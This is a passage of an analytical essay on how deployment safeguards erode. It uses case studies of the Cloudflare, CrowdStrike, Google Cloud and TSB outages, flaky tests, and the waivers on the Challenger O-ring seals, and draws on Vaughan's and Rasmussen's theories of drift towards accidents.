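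That morning engineers were changing permissions on the database that produced the file. Wherever the change had taken effect, the database returned many traits twice. The model normally used about 60 traits, and the servers' software allowed up to 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting it. Customers on an older version saw no crash, but every request got a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots also blocked many real visitors.

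Cloudflare was rolling out the permissions change gradually, but this did not contain the damage, because the database kept working and the harm appeared in a different system that received its output all at once. The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to find. Each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database produced it, so the network kept failing and recovering, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the trouble began. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

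Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The firewall had to examine more of each request, so engineers raised the amount it held in memory from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They released this urgent change gradually, and during the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a setting that disables a rule across the whole network within seconds.

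Engineers followed the written procedure for the kill switch. They had used it before, but never on this type of rule, and doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Cloudflare (2025) reports that failures began at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and reached their full extent a minute later. They lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the network's HTTP traffic.

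Although the urgent change had gone through the staged rollout, engineers bypassed it to turn off a tool, which was only housekeeping. *Code Orange* attributes the speed to the need to get ahead of attackers, but the first account is more convincing on this point. According to that account, the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so engineers could have turned it off over an hour with no loss of protection. A kill switch deserves its exemption when something is already failing, as in 2019, when one ended the outage. At other times it should go through the staged rollout like any other configuration change.

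On the day of the November outage, Cloudflare listed repairs that included more global kill switches and stricter checks on its own configuration files, but no staged rollout. By 5 December it was working on one but hadn't finished. It could hardly have finished in 17 days, since Gergely estimates in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that staging every global configuration file could take months. But Cloudflare had known since 2019 that an unstaged change could take down its whole network.

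The eventual repair centred on a new system called Snapstone. A team decides which configuration to treat as one unit, such as a data file or an on-off setting. Snapstone packages a change to that unit, releases it gradually, monitors health measures and undoes the change automatically if they worsen. Cloudflare already used this method for software. Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues explain in *Scaling with safety* that the company had adopted it because testing will inevitably miss some bugs.

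Snapstone makes gradual release of configuration the default. Cloudflare reported in May 2026 that teams could stage configuration before Snapstone, but each had to do much of the work itself, and many parts of the network had no staging. This probably explains much of the gap between 2019 and 2025. If a careful release takes weeks of extra engineering and a fast one takes none, most teams will choose the fast one without ever deciding that their data is safe.

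Cloudflare says that this work, engineering rules that AI reviewers enforce, and changes to how its software handles bad data would together have prevented both outages. This is credible for the November file, since the fault appeared as soon as a server loaded it. The company says configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", but it gives no figure for the rest. Teams also have to bring each kind of configuration into Snapstone, so an overlooked one could remain exempt.

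Removing an exemption also carries risks. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare had another outage while automating a manual step in its service for customers who bring their own IP addresses. According to Cloudflare (2026), the faulty change was part of the same repair programme and was meant to move such work towards safe, gradual deployment.

### CrowdStrike's Channel File 291

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first, new versions of the sensor, went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Cautious customers could stay one or two versions behind.

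CrowdStrike's Rapid Response Content, which configures what behaviour its sensor detects, had no staged rollout. Customers who had chosen an older sensor for safety still received new content at the same time as everyone else. A kernel driver read this content, although the content itself, as CrowdStrike stresses, "is not code or a kernel driver". Each new Windows sensor passed Microsoft's certification tests with the content files available at the time, but those tests did not cover the sensor with content released later.

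On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two new detection rules in a file called Channel File 291. This was a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques. One of the rules crashed Windows computers.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule whose definition listed 21 fields, although the sensor supplied only 20 values. Nobody had noticed because the test rules and all the earlier live ones had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. One of the new rules required specific text in that field, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list into invalid memory, and crashed.

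The Content Validator, a program meant to stop faulty rules, was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values, as the definition said, so it found no fault in the new rule. More checks against the same definition would have missed the fault too. Running the rule on a single ordinary Windows machine would very likely have exposed it, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of the relevant kind of activity.

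CrowdStrike says it released the rules because of a stress test in March, trust in the Validator and the success of earlier deployments. Four earlier rules of this type, one in March and three in April, had not used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Quick reversal is one of the main arguments for exempting data from a gate, but here it helped only the computers that had not yet received the file. Even ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of the level before the update. Cloudflare could restore its own servers within minutes or hours, but CrowdStrike's update had stopped its customers' machines. A company that sends data to other people's computers therefore has a stronger reason to release it in stages.

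CrowdStrike now releases Rapid Response Content to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a waiting period at each step. Customers can choose when and where they receive it. The company also corrected the number of values and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. This length check may be the most useful change, because it protects against some faulty rules that pass every earlier check.

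### Google Cloud's quota policy

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 did not involve security content. Google's Service Control system checks that each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota, or usage limit. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

On 29 May Google added code for new quota checks to Service Control and released it region by region. The staged rollout found no fault because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. Two weeks later a policy with blank fields entered the database, and the system copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed and restarted repeatedly in every region at the same time.

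The code's staged rollout could not have caught this fault, even at a slower pace, because Google had tested the new code in every region but only with the old data. Exempting data from the gate had therefore weakened the gate for code as well. To catch the fault, Google would have had to supply the new kind of policy during the code rollout or release the policy itself gradually.

Google had built a "red button" that could turn off the new checks. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had turned the checks off everywhere within 40. Google's large us-central1 region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because all the restarting servers overloaded the database. Google's preliminary statement, which Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reproduces, lists more than 70 affected products, including Gmail and Google Calendar.

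The data went out instantly because quotas apply worldwide, and Google wanted every region to have the same limits. Google has since promised to audit every system that uses globally copied data and to spread such data gradually, whatever the business need for speed. This promise is broader than Cloudflare's in 2019 because it covers systems that had not yet failed.

Google also said it would make Service Control "fail open", so that requests still go through if a check breaks. That is sensible for quotas, since a customer who briefly exceeds a limit does little harm. Failing open is harder to justify for AI safety filters. Google Cloud (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted the safety filter that all Gemini models share, raising error rates for customers of its Vertex AI platform for nearly two hours. If that filter had failed open, users might have received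 unfiltered answers. Google promised to add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts, which is probably the better fix when a company can't accept either refused or unchecked requests.

### How many exempted changes are urgent?

There is a strong case for releasing security content quickly. Website owners often take weeks to install a patch, and a firewall provider can protect thousands of sites in the meantime. In May 2019, soon after the announcement of a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software, Cloudflare saw a large spike in attempts to exploit it. Cloudflare had used its fast route to release a protective rule, and a slower rollout would have left some customers exposed as attacks increased.

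Releasing a firewall rule early can prevent break-ins, but only if the rule can block the flaw. In May 2026 Cloudflare told customers that its firewall could not block several newly announced vulnerabilities in website software and urged them to update.

This argument justifies speed only for changes that respond to an attack, and most of the changes behind these outages did not.

| Outage | Change that skipped the staged rollout | Was it urgent? | First sign of trouble |
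|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | Firewall rule in simulate mode | No | Alert after 3 minutes |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Rule to gather data on possible new techniques | Apparently not | Next relevant event in Windows |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Quota policy | No | Engineers responding within 2 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Bot-detection file, renewed every 5 minutes | Rarely, if ever | Automated test failed 3 minutes after the first customer errors |
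| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Switching off a test tool | No | Full impact after 1 minute |

Five failures can't show what share of all exempted changes were urgent. The 476 firewall changes of 2019 are a better sample because they include changes that caused no trouble. Graham-Cumming doesn't say how many were urgent, but at eight a day, most were almost certainly routine. If the share matched the 3–5% of changes that were emergencies at the firms the FCA reviewed, 14 to 24 of the 476 would have needed the fast route.

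At that pace, Cloudflare would release about 2,900 rules a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one unstaged rule in 3,000 can take down the network. Releasing every rule instantly would then cause about one global outage a year. Releasing only the urgent 5% instantly would cause one about every 20 years, or every seven years if urgent rules were three times as risky. One in 3,000 is probably too high, since Cloudflare had gone six years without a global outage before July 2019. But at any failure rate, staging the routine 95% removes most of the risk without slowing the urgent rules.

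Cloudflare's view changed within a month. In its account of the November outage, it called rapid release of the bot-detection file critical. By 19 December, it had concluded that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Engineers staged the fix for the React flaw even though the flaw was critical, which supports the later view. The company has also accepted some delay in emergency firewall releases. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that Cloudflare issued six rules against a flaw called Java4Shell on 18 November 2026. By default, the rules only logged matches, to limit the risk of blocking legitimate traffic.

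Even an urgent change can usually wait a few minutes. The faults in the table all appeared very quickly, so running each change on a small share of machines for ten minutes would probably have exposed them. In the earlier example of active attackers, waiting ten minutes costs about $3,300, while skipping the gate costs $50,000. A ten-minute trial would miss slower faults, such as the delayed crash in Azure Front Door, so routine changes should still have longer trials.

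There are two reasonable objections to narrowing the fast route. Engineers who use a route eight times a day know that it works, but one kept for rare emergencies needs regular drills, as Cloudflare's emergency access does. Staff may also start calling routine changes urgent. However, each false claim leaves a record that a reviewer can question, while a routine change on an exempt path looks normal.

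Effort and delay are stronger objections for small companies. Gergely notes that staged configuration takes a lot of work, slows every release and has no visible benefit when it succeeds, and he thinks it makes little sense for smaller products. That seems right for a company whose software runs on a few machines, where a bad setting affects few people and an engineer can quickly reverse it. Such a company can still have its software reject a file that is suddenly twice its usual size. This check takes almost no time and would probably have stopped Cloudflare's faulty file in November 2025.

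## Waived checks under deadline pressure

A waiver lets a single release skip a gate. Somebody has to decide whether to grant it while other people wait for that release, whereas a company can exempt a whole class of changes with one decision.

### What a proper waiver contains

An online shop plans to launch a new checkout page on Monday. The page must first pass a load test, which simulates many customers ordering at once. The target is 1,000 orders a minute, but on Friday the page handles only 700. If the developer requests a waiver, they should state plainly that the test failed and by how much. They should also explain why the launch shouldn't wait, such as a television advert on Tuesday, and what the waiver would cover, perhaps only this version of the page in one country.

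Someone responsible for the shop's reliability should approve the waiver, rather than the manager who booked the advert. Because the page has not been shown to cope with a rush, the waiver also needs a substitute safeguard, such as a cap of 500 orders a minute with a queue for everyone else. It also needs an expiry date, perhaps two weeks away, by which the page must pass the test or the shop goes back to the old page.

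Each part of a waiver can weaken while the form still looks complete. A developer writes that the load test is "outstanding", and the approver can't tell whether the page failed or nobody ran the test. The reason given is "business need", which would fit any release. A team widens the scope by reusing the waiver for the next version. The reliability lead is on holiday, so the manager with the advert signs instead. The safeguard becomes a promise to "monitor closely", which limits the damage only if somebody watches a particular number and can act on it.

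The expiry date is probably the weakest part, since extending a waiver takes a minute and fixing the page may take weeks. Repeated extensions turn a waiver into an exemption without anyone deciding to grant one.

### Why deadlines favour the waiver

In this invented example, postponing the launch would waste $100,000 of advertising. Launching on time carries a 2% chance of a failure that would cost $10 million, an expected loss of $200,000, so the shop should wait.

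The manager who booked the advert faces different costs. A delay is certain to waste money, the loss comes on Tuesday, and everyone knows whose advert it was. A failure is unlikely and might come weeks later, when customers and support staff would suffer most of the harm and several teams would share the blame. If the manager bears the whole cost of a delay but only a tenth of the cost of a failure, they are weighing $100,000 against $20,000, so a sensible, honest manager will ask for the waiver.

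Testing also comes near the end of most projects, so delays at any earlier stage cut into the time left for it. If the code is two months late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers lose two months. People who test AI models before release have complained of the same problem.

Some deadlines justify waiving a check. A shop that misses the Christmas season loses sales it can't recover, and a late security fix leaves customers exposed. An approver can learn a lot about a deadline by asking who set it, on what information, and what exactly would happen if the release slipped by a month.

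### TSB's migration in 2018

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving TSB to a version of Sabadell's own system. Two regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the soundness of banks, later investigated the move.

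The PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) describes how TSB's planners worked backwards from a deadline at the end of 2017. They chose 5 November 2017 before they had finished listing what the new system had to do. In September 2017, TSB acknowledged that the date had been "based on very little information" and had served as a "forcing mechanism" to make staff and suppliers work quickly.

By then the bank clearly couldn't meet the deadline. A consultancy used the previous five months' progress to estimate how long TSB needed to finish its acceptance tests, in which bank staff check that each function works. Even assuming that the pace would pick up, it estimated 33 weeks for the full set of tests and 23 weeks, to the end of February 2018, for a reduced set. TSB's new plan scheduled a slightly larger reduced set to be almost finished by the end of December. Nearly a month before its board approved the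 plan, the bank had told the public that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018.

TSB later hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate. According to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*, the lawyers faulted the board for not asking why a four-month delay was enough when parts of the project were seven months behind.

Pressure to keep the new date grew in early 2018. TSB learned in January that it had to migrate by June to keep using its own risk estimates when calculating how much capital it needed. In February Sabadell told investors that the migration would happen on 21 April.

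The new plan included 15 principles meant to make the migration safer, and TSB departed from three of them. It had promised to run fewer kinds of work in parallel, but acceptance tests continued into April alongside the tests meant to follow them. TSB finished only by postponing some features until after the migration. Load tests began before the features they needed were complete, so some failed for that reason alone. Testers had to repeat them, which left even less time. When the internet bank missed its load target, TSB lowered the target, according to Tech Monitor's account of the Slaughter and May report.

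| Planned check | What happened | What the board heard |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests finished by January | Ran into April, with some features postponed | Told, with the postponed features |
| A clean trial of the data transfer before dress rehearsals | TSB began the rehearsals without one | Told on 10 April |
| A separate phase repeating earlier tests on the final code | Dropped for lack of time, though teams did some repeat testing | Told on 10 April |
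| Load test across both data centres | Ran on one data centre | Nobody escalated the decision |

The omission in the last row did the clearest damage, and it began with an earlier waiver. The plan in TSB's contract was to run load tests on a rehearsal copy of the live system. None was available, and in August 2017 the bank's internal auditors warned about going without one. TSB accepted the risk and promised to have a copy closer to the migration. By January it had postponed the copy until after the migration because the machines intended for it were being used for extra trials of the data transfer.

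Testers had to run most load tests on the live system, which already served cash machines and mortgages. On 28 February TSB's testing committee decided to test both data centres together, as they would operate after the migration. SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary building the system, then proposed testing only one, because the full test would have put cash machines out of service for three or four hours. TSB agreed informally and kept no record.

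Nobody wrote a waiver, because TSB's IT staff saw the decision as a technical choice that carried no risk. They assumed that suppliers had set up the two data centres identically, so if one could carry the load, two could carry it easily. That reasoning is sound for capacity, but it doesn't cover how the two centres work together. After the migration, customers who had logged in at one data centre were sometimes sent to the other, which had no record of them, and saw a message that their session had expired. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) concludes that the full test would probably have revealed the problem.

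TSB had weakened another check on the same data centres. According to the FCA, the bank did not require design documents from SABIS and agreed to accept configuration documents instead, although these could not show whether the centres matched the design. In February 2018 TSB decided that it didn't need the full set of those either. These decisions left it more dependent on the tests.

The board asked some of the right questions. On 10 April it heard that the separate phase of repeat tests had not taken place, and it asked the executives whether the testing as a whole was adequate. They said they would answer on 18 April, the day of the decision. The memo recommending the migration ran to 972 pages. The 65-page report on the load tests came out on the afternoon before the meeting. It presented the use of only one data centre in the tests as good news, since the live system would have twice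 the capacity. Neither the report nor its two-page summary mentioned any risk.

Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, told the BBC that the decision had been kept from him and the board. Williams (2019) reported that Slaughter and May also found that the head of IT had failed to alert management to problems with the system. The board probably didn't know about the missing test, but it knew enough about the other tests to ask for more time, and TSB had a reserve date in May.

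The number of known defects is disputed. The BBC reported that TSB's board was told of about 800 when more than 2,000 were open. Tech Monitor reports that Slaughter and May counted 4,424 defects at launch, and that TSB considered only 98 of them relevant to the migration. The law firm replied that the bank had wrongly excluded several major categories. A waiver that lists known defects is of little use unless people agree on what counts as a known defect.

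Most worryingly, the PRA found that executives asked the bank's independent risk team to wind up its oversight of the project on 8 April, about two weeks before the migration, partly so that it wouldn't raise new problems that nobody had time to fix. The team could still make observations but apparently made none.

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20–22 April. The data arrived safely, but up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking, some for several weeks, and the bank could not return to Lloyds's system. Telephone banking and branches also had faults, which the missing test would not necessarily have found. According to the FCA, TSB received 225,492 complaints in the following year and did not return to normal until 10 December. The BBC puts the total cost at £330 million and Tech Monitor at £366 million. According to Bank of England figures, the two regulators fined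 the bank £48.65 million, and the PRA separately fined its former chief information officer £81,620.

TSB has defended the programme as the product of more than four years of planning and testing, and the regulators accept that the bank always intended to wait until it was ready. But "ready" needs a definition that people can't adjust as the date approaches. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports that IBM, in a review written days after the migration, said it had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live.

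### How temporary waivers pile up

TSB's waiver for the promised rehearsal copy is typical of temporary waivers, because the deadline moved while the waiver stayed in force. Before the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA managers similarly waived a launch restriction concerning the space shuttle's booster seals for flight after flight.

When the flow is steady, the number of open waivers equals the number granted per week times the average number of weeks each stays open. If a company grants five a week and each lasts four weeks, 20 are open at any time. If each lasts forty weeks, 200 are open. A manager who looks only at new approvals won't notice the increase, since the company still grants five a week, and the total takes most of a year to build up. The same formula gives the average life of a waiver. If a company has a steady 200 open waivers and grants five a week, they last forty weeks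 on average, even if the forms list two-week expiry dates.

Waivers tend to last because the pressure to close them disappears after the release. The developer moves to the next project, nothing has visibly broken, and the repair competes with work that somebody is waiting for.

A large stock of waivers is also riskier than it appears when each is considered alone, because an approver usually judges each one as if the other checks were in place. Twenty waivers make 190 possible pairs, and 200 make 19,900. Most pairs are unrelated, but TSB had to run its load tests on the live system because it had no rehearsal copy, and it then tested only one data centre to protect the live system. Someone who had seen both decisions on one list might have noticed the connection.

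### Tests that fail at random

Some waivers are reasonable responses to a bad test. Engineers call a test flaky if it can fail even when the change is fine, for example because the network was slow or two processes finished in an unusual order.

Suppose ten out of 1,000 changes are broken, and the test catches nine of them. If 5% of the 990 good changes fail at random, that adds about 50 false alarms. Only nine of the roughly 59 failures, or about 15%, are then real. If each failure takes an hour to investigate, the team spends about six and a half hours for every real fault it finds. Because most failures are false alarms, a developer with a deadline will soon start to assume that the test is wrong.

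These proportions are realistic. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an older finding from Google that flakiness caused 84% of the failures in tests that had previously passed. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) describes the 84% more cautiously, as the share of these failures that involved a flaky test. The difference matters because a flaky test can also fail because of a real bug.

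Rerunning the test takes little effort and filters out most false alarms. If the random failures are independent, only about 2.5 of the 990 good changes will fail twice. The nine broken changes will fail again if their faults are consistent, so 78% of the repeated failures are real, which makes a second failure much better evidence of a fault than the first.

*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) studied reruns in 1,960 open-source Java projects that use GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. Excluding runs that had only been waiting for approval, developers reran 52,610 builds. In 68% of these, at least one job both failed and succeeded on the same code. Developers mostly rerun failures they already doubt, so this percentage doesn't apply to failures in general. The median wait for a final result was two hours for rerun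 builds, compared with about two minutes for other builds.

Repeated reruns weaken the gate. About 10,400 of the flaky builds needed more than one rerun before the result changed, and a few needed 20. A developer who reruns a test until it passes will eventually get most intermittent bugs through. If a real bug makes the test fail nine times in ten, the test still has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Even a job marked as successful may not have done all its work. *On the Illusion of Success* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2025) examines these "silent failures".

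Other developers leave the test failing and carry on. *Stuck on Red?* (Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30.9 million GitHub Actions runs from February to September 2026. About one run in ten failed, and 75.8% of the failures directly followed another failure. In three in five of the longer failing streaks, developers added changes while the check was still failing.

Some of those changes were presumably attempts at a repair, and not every automated job is a test, so this doesn't show that most developers ignore failures. Most streaks ended within hours, but the one in five that lasted more than a day made up 91.7% of the total time checks spent failing. While a check is already failing, a new fault may cause no visible change. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues also found that 41.8% of streaks ended without any change to the code, so developers learn that waiting often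 works.

The paper summarises two smaller studies that point in different directions. Khatami and colleagues looked closely at 21 projects and found that developers most often fixed failures within minutes or hours. Shirakawa and colleagues looked for tests that kept failing across several changes in 27 projects and found them in only four. These repeated failures made up 42.9% of all test failures in the study, and the changes made while the tests were failing were rarely bug fixes. Ignoring tests therefore seems to be a habit of particular teams more than of developers in general.

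Developers interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) said that people accept new flaky tests more readily in a system that already has many, which helps explain how the habit spreads. One warned that colleagues dismiss a failure as "just a flake" when the product itself has an intermittent bug.

A team can also quarantine a flaky test, so that it still runs and reports its result but can no longer block a release. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) describes this as common in industry. Some developers instead write code that skips a test on the operating system where it is flaky. The study proposes a tool that skips tests only in the environments where they are flaky, and reports which ones it skipped and why.

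Quarantining a test is much better than deleting it, because it preserves the waiver's scope and reason. The quarantine still needs an expiry date, because quarantined tests pile up like any other waiver while the release system shows that every required check has passed.

### How skipped prevention creates urgent work

Repairing a flaky test takes time from the next release, and a successful repair has no visible result. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at MIT, described the general problem in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001).

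In Repenning and Sterman's model, a team's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, or how much each hour achieves. Capability declines unless people spend time on maintenance, training and better methods. When output falls short, a manager can ask for longer hours or invest in capability, which takes months to pay off. The manager can also let staff spend less time on prevention, which raises output immediately because capability declines slowly. Later the machines break down or the faults multiply, output drops again, and the manager presses even harder. They call this a capability trap.

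A manager who applies pressure sees output rise within days. By the time it falls, many other things have changed, so it is hard to trace the fall to the pressure. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers then tend to blame the staff for being careless, which seems to justify more pressure. Moving people to prevention instead lowers output before raising it, so a manager who judges the change by its first month will abandon it.

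One cut in prevention can trap a team if it causes more hours of repairs than it saves. A team that normally spends 80 hours a month on prevention might skip 40 of them to meet a deadline. If each skipped hour causes an hour and a half of urgent repairs a month later, the team faces 60 hours of repairs. If it takes those hours from prevention too, it faces 90 hours of repairs the month after, more than its whole prevention budget. If each skipped hour causes only half an hour of repairs, the extra work shrinks from 20 hours to 10 and then fades away, so an occasional waiver is harmless.

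The evidence for the model comes mainly from case studies of companies that tried to improve their processes, in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals and cars. At one division of an American carmaker, managers introduced a better product development process, but engineers skipped much of it because their current projects were already late. Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) compares plants at the chemical company DuPont, which was spending more on maintenance than the leading firms in its industry while its equipment ran less of the time. Plants that moved effort into planned maintenance became more reliable and cut their maintenance costs, while costs rose at similar plants that did not. Nobody assigned the plants at random, so better managers may explain part of the difference.

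TSB's load tests fit the model well, because starting them early to save time caused failures that used up more time. Flaky tests fit it less clearly. *Cross-Project Flakiness* cites a study of industrial software in which flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, or about an hour in a 40-hour week. That wouldn't overwhelm a team, though it is a nuisance. But the figure counts only time spent dealing with the tests, not the harm from real bugs that reached users after people stopped trusting test failures.

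## How past successes loosen the rules

When an engineer skips a check and nothing breaks, the team gains a reason to skip it again. After a year of harmless bypasses, people may believe that the check is unnecessary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually starts to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

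### The Challenger seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was made of steel segments. A rubber O-ring sealed each joint between segments, and a second ring served as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them.

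NASA's response to a flight in February 1984 is an example of normalization. Inspectors found two burned O-rings, a sign of danger. Thiokol's engineers justified the risk by calculating that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring and pointing to a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. NASA accepted the risk on this margin of about 5% and cleared the next flight. Reviewers now treated some erosion as normal and compared later damage with that baseline instead of the original standard, which allowed no damage. The cycle repeated with each new kind of damage.

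In January 1985 the shuttle launched at 53°F (12°C), its coldest launch until then, and hot gas got past the first O-ring in several joints. Thiokol told NASA that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page briefing mentioned the cold as a likely factor, but the single chart shown at the highest-level review left temperature out.

The next serious warning came from a flight in April 1985. When engineers took a booster apart in June, they found that one ring had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. It had never sealed, and gas had started to burn the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then imposed a launch constraint. By NASA's definition, a constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to think it would not occur on the coming flight.

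Mulloy waived the constraint for every later flight. He told the Commission that the constraint required his team to check, before each launch, that recent damage was within its experience and that its earlier analysis still held. The Commission counted six waivers in a row before Challenger, but found no mention of them or of the constraint in the briefing documents for the pre-launch reviews. Senior managers apparently didn't know the constraint existed.

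In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although engineers were still working on a repair. Brian Russell, who wrote the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." The system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it nobody raised the constraint in the review for that flight.

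Vaughan started her research expecting to find misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the National Archives she found that NASA had a clear decision process and consistently followed it. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997), she concludes that the Challenger launch was a mistake by people who were following the rules as they understood them. They expected an experimental vehicle to come back with some damage, and a 1981 NASA document described how to decide which remaining risks were acceptable. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the launch had repeatedly recommended going ahead with earlier flights that used the same seals.

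Vaughan also explains why the warnings seemed weaker at the time than they do now. Several undamaged flights might follow a damaged one, which suggested the latest fix had worked. The damage of January 1985 followed three unusually cold nights, so it seemed unlikely to recur. By mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight, and engineers took this regularity as a sign that they understood the erosion.

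The engineers had a real reason to expect more damage. NASA had raised the air pressure in a leak test, which gave better assurance that the rings were in place but also blew holes in the putty that protected them. According to the Presidential Commission, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then 88% as the pressure went up. The test was meant to protect the rings but was helping to damage them, and the extra damage looked like confirmation of the engineers' theory.

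Vaughan's claim that managers broke no launch rules needs some qualification, because the Commission found that NASA required staff to report launch constraints to the next level of management and that the booster managers had not done so. Vaughan also writes in *System Effects* that everyone at the agency knew about the seal problem, but the Commission lists senior officials who said they didn't, including the head of the astronaut office. Her main point still holds, because the people who assessed the seals mostly believed they were safe and had calculations to support this.

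On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. NASA managers demanded the rigorous numerical argument they normally required, which the engineers didn't have. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Vaughan notes that this standard of proof suited a decision to launch, but that a hunch should have been enough to delay it. The same problem can arise at a deployment gate if a worried engineer has to prove that a release will fail.

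Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette". Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan, who rejected the comparison because engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that flying was safe. Feynman was right that earlier flights had not lowered the risk, and Vaughan was probably right about what people believed. Her account implies that replacing the managers would not have been enough, since new ones would face the same pressures and inherit the same baseline.

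After Challenger, NASA transferred managers or let them retire early, and rewrote many procedures. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after foam struck the wing, another problem it had accepted on earlier flights. The official investigation found the same organisational causes as in 1986. This supports Vaughan's theory, though less than an independent finding would, because she worked on the investigation's staff.

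### Why work drifts towards accidents

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes broke, beyond the second staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, and both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

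People notice costs and effort every day, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident. In a system with several safeguards, weakening one often has no visible effect because the others still work. The safety of one team's shortcut then depends on what other teams are doing.

Suppose a company's tests catch 90% of faulty releases and its staged rollout catches 90% of the rest, so 1% of faulty releases reach all users. The test team drops some slow tests, which lowers its detection rate to 50%. If the rollout still works as before, 5% now escape, which the team may consider tolerable. But the rollout team, assuming the tests are thorough, has shortened its waiting time, and its detection rate has also fallen to 50%. Each team correctly estimated the effect of its own change but assumed the other check was as strong as before, so neither expected that 25% of faulty releases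 would reach all users.

Rasmussen thought safety campaigns would counter this drift only while they kept up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible and help people recover when they got close to it. His model explains why work can drift in a dangerous direction without anyone deciding to take more risk, but a company can't use it to work out how far away the boundary is.

NASA faced both kinds of pressure. It had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, according to Vaughan, and managers and engineers worked evenings and weekends to keep up with the paperwork for each launch. Vaughan says NASA always halted flights for a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay the schedule to investigate an ambiguous problem that the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

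### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations learn little from these events because managers count them as successes.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, students ran the daily operations of a simulated Mars rover, with payoffs that depended on their performance. All saw data on wheel failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and argue that a near miss lowers the risk they feel. An engineer can therefore quote the correct failure rate for a bypass and still feel safer about it than that rate warrants.

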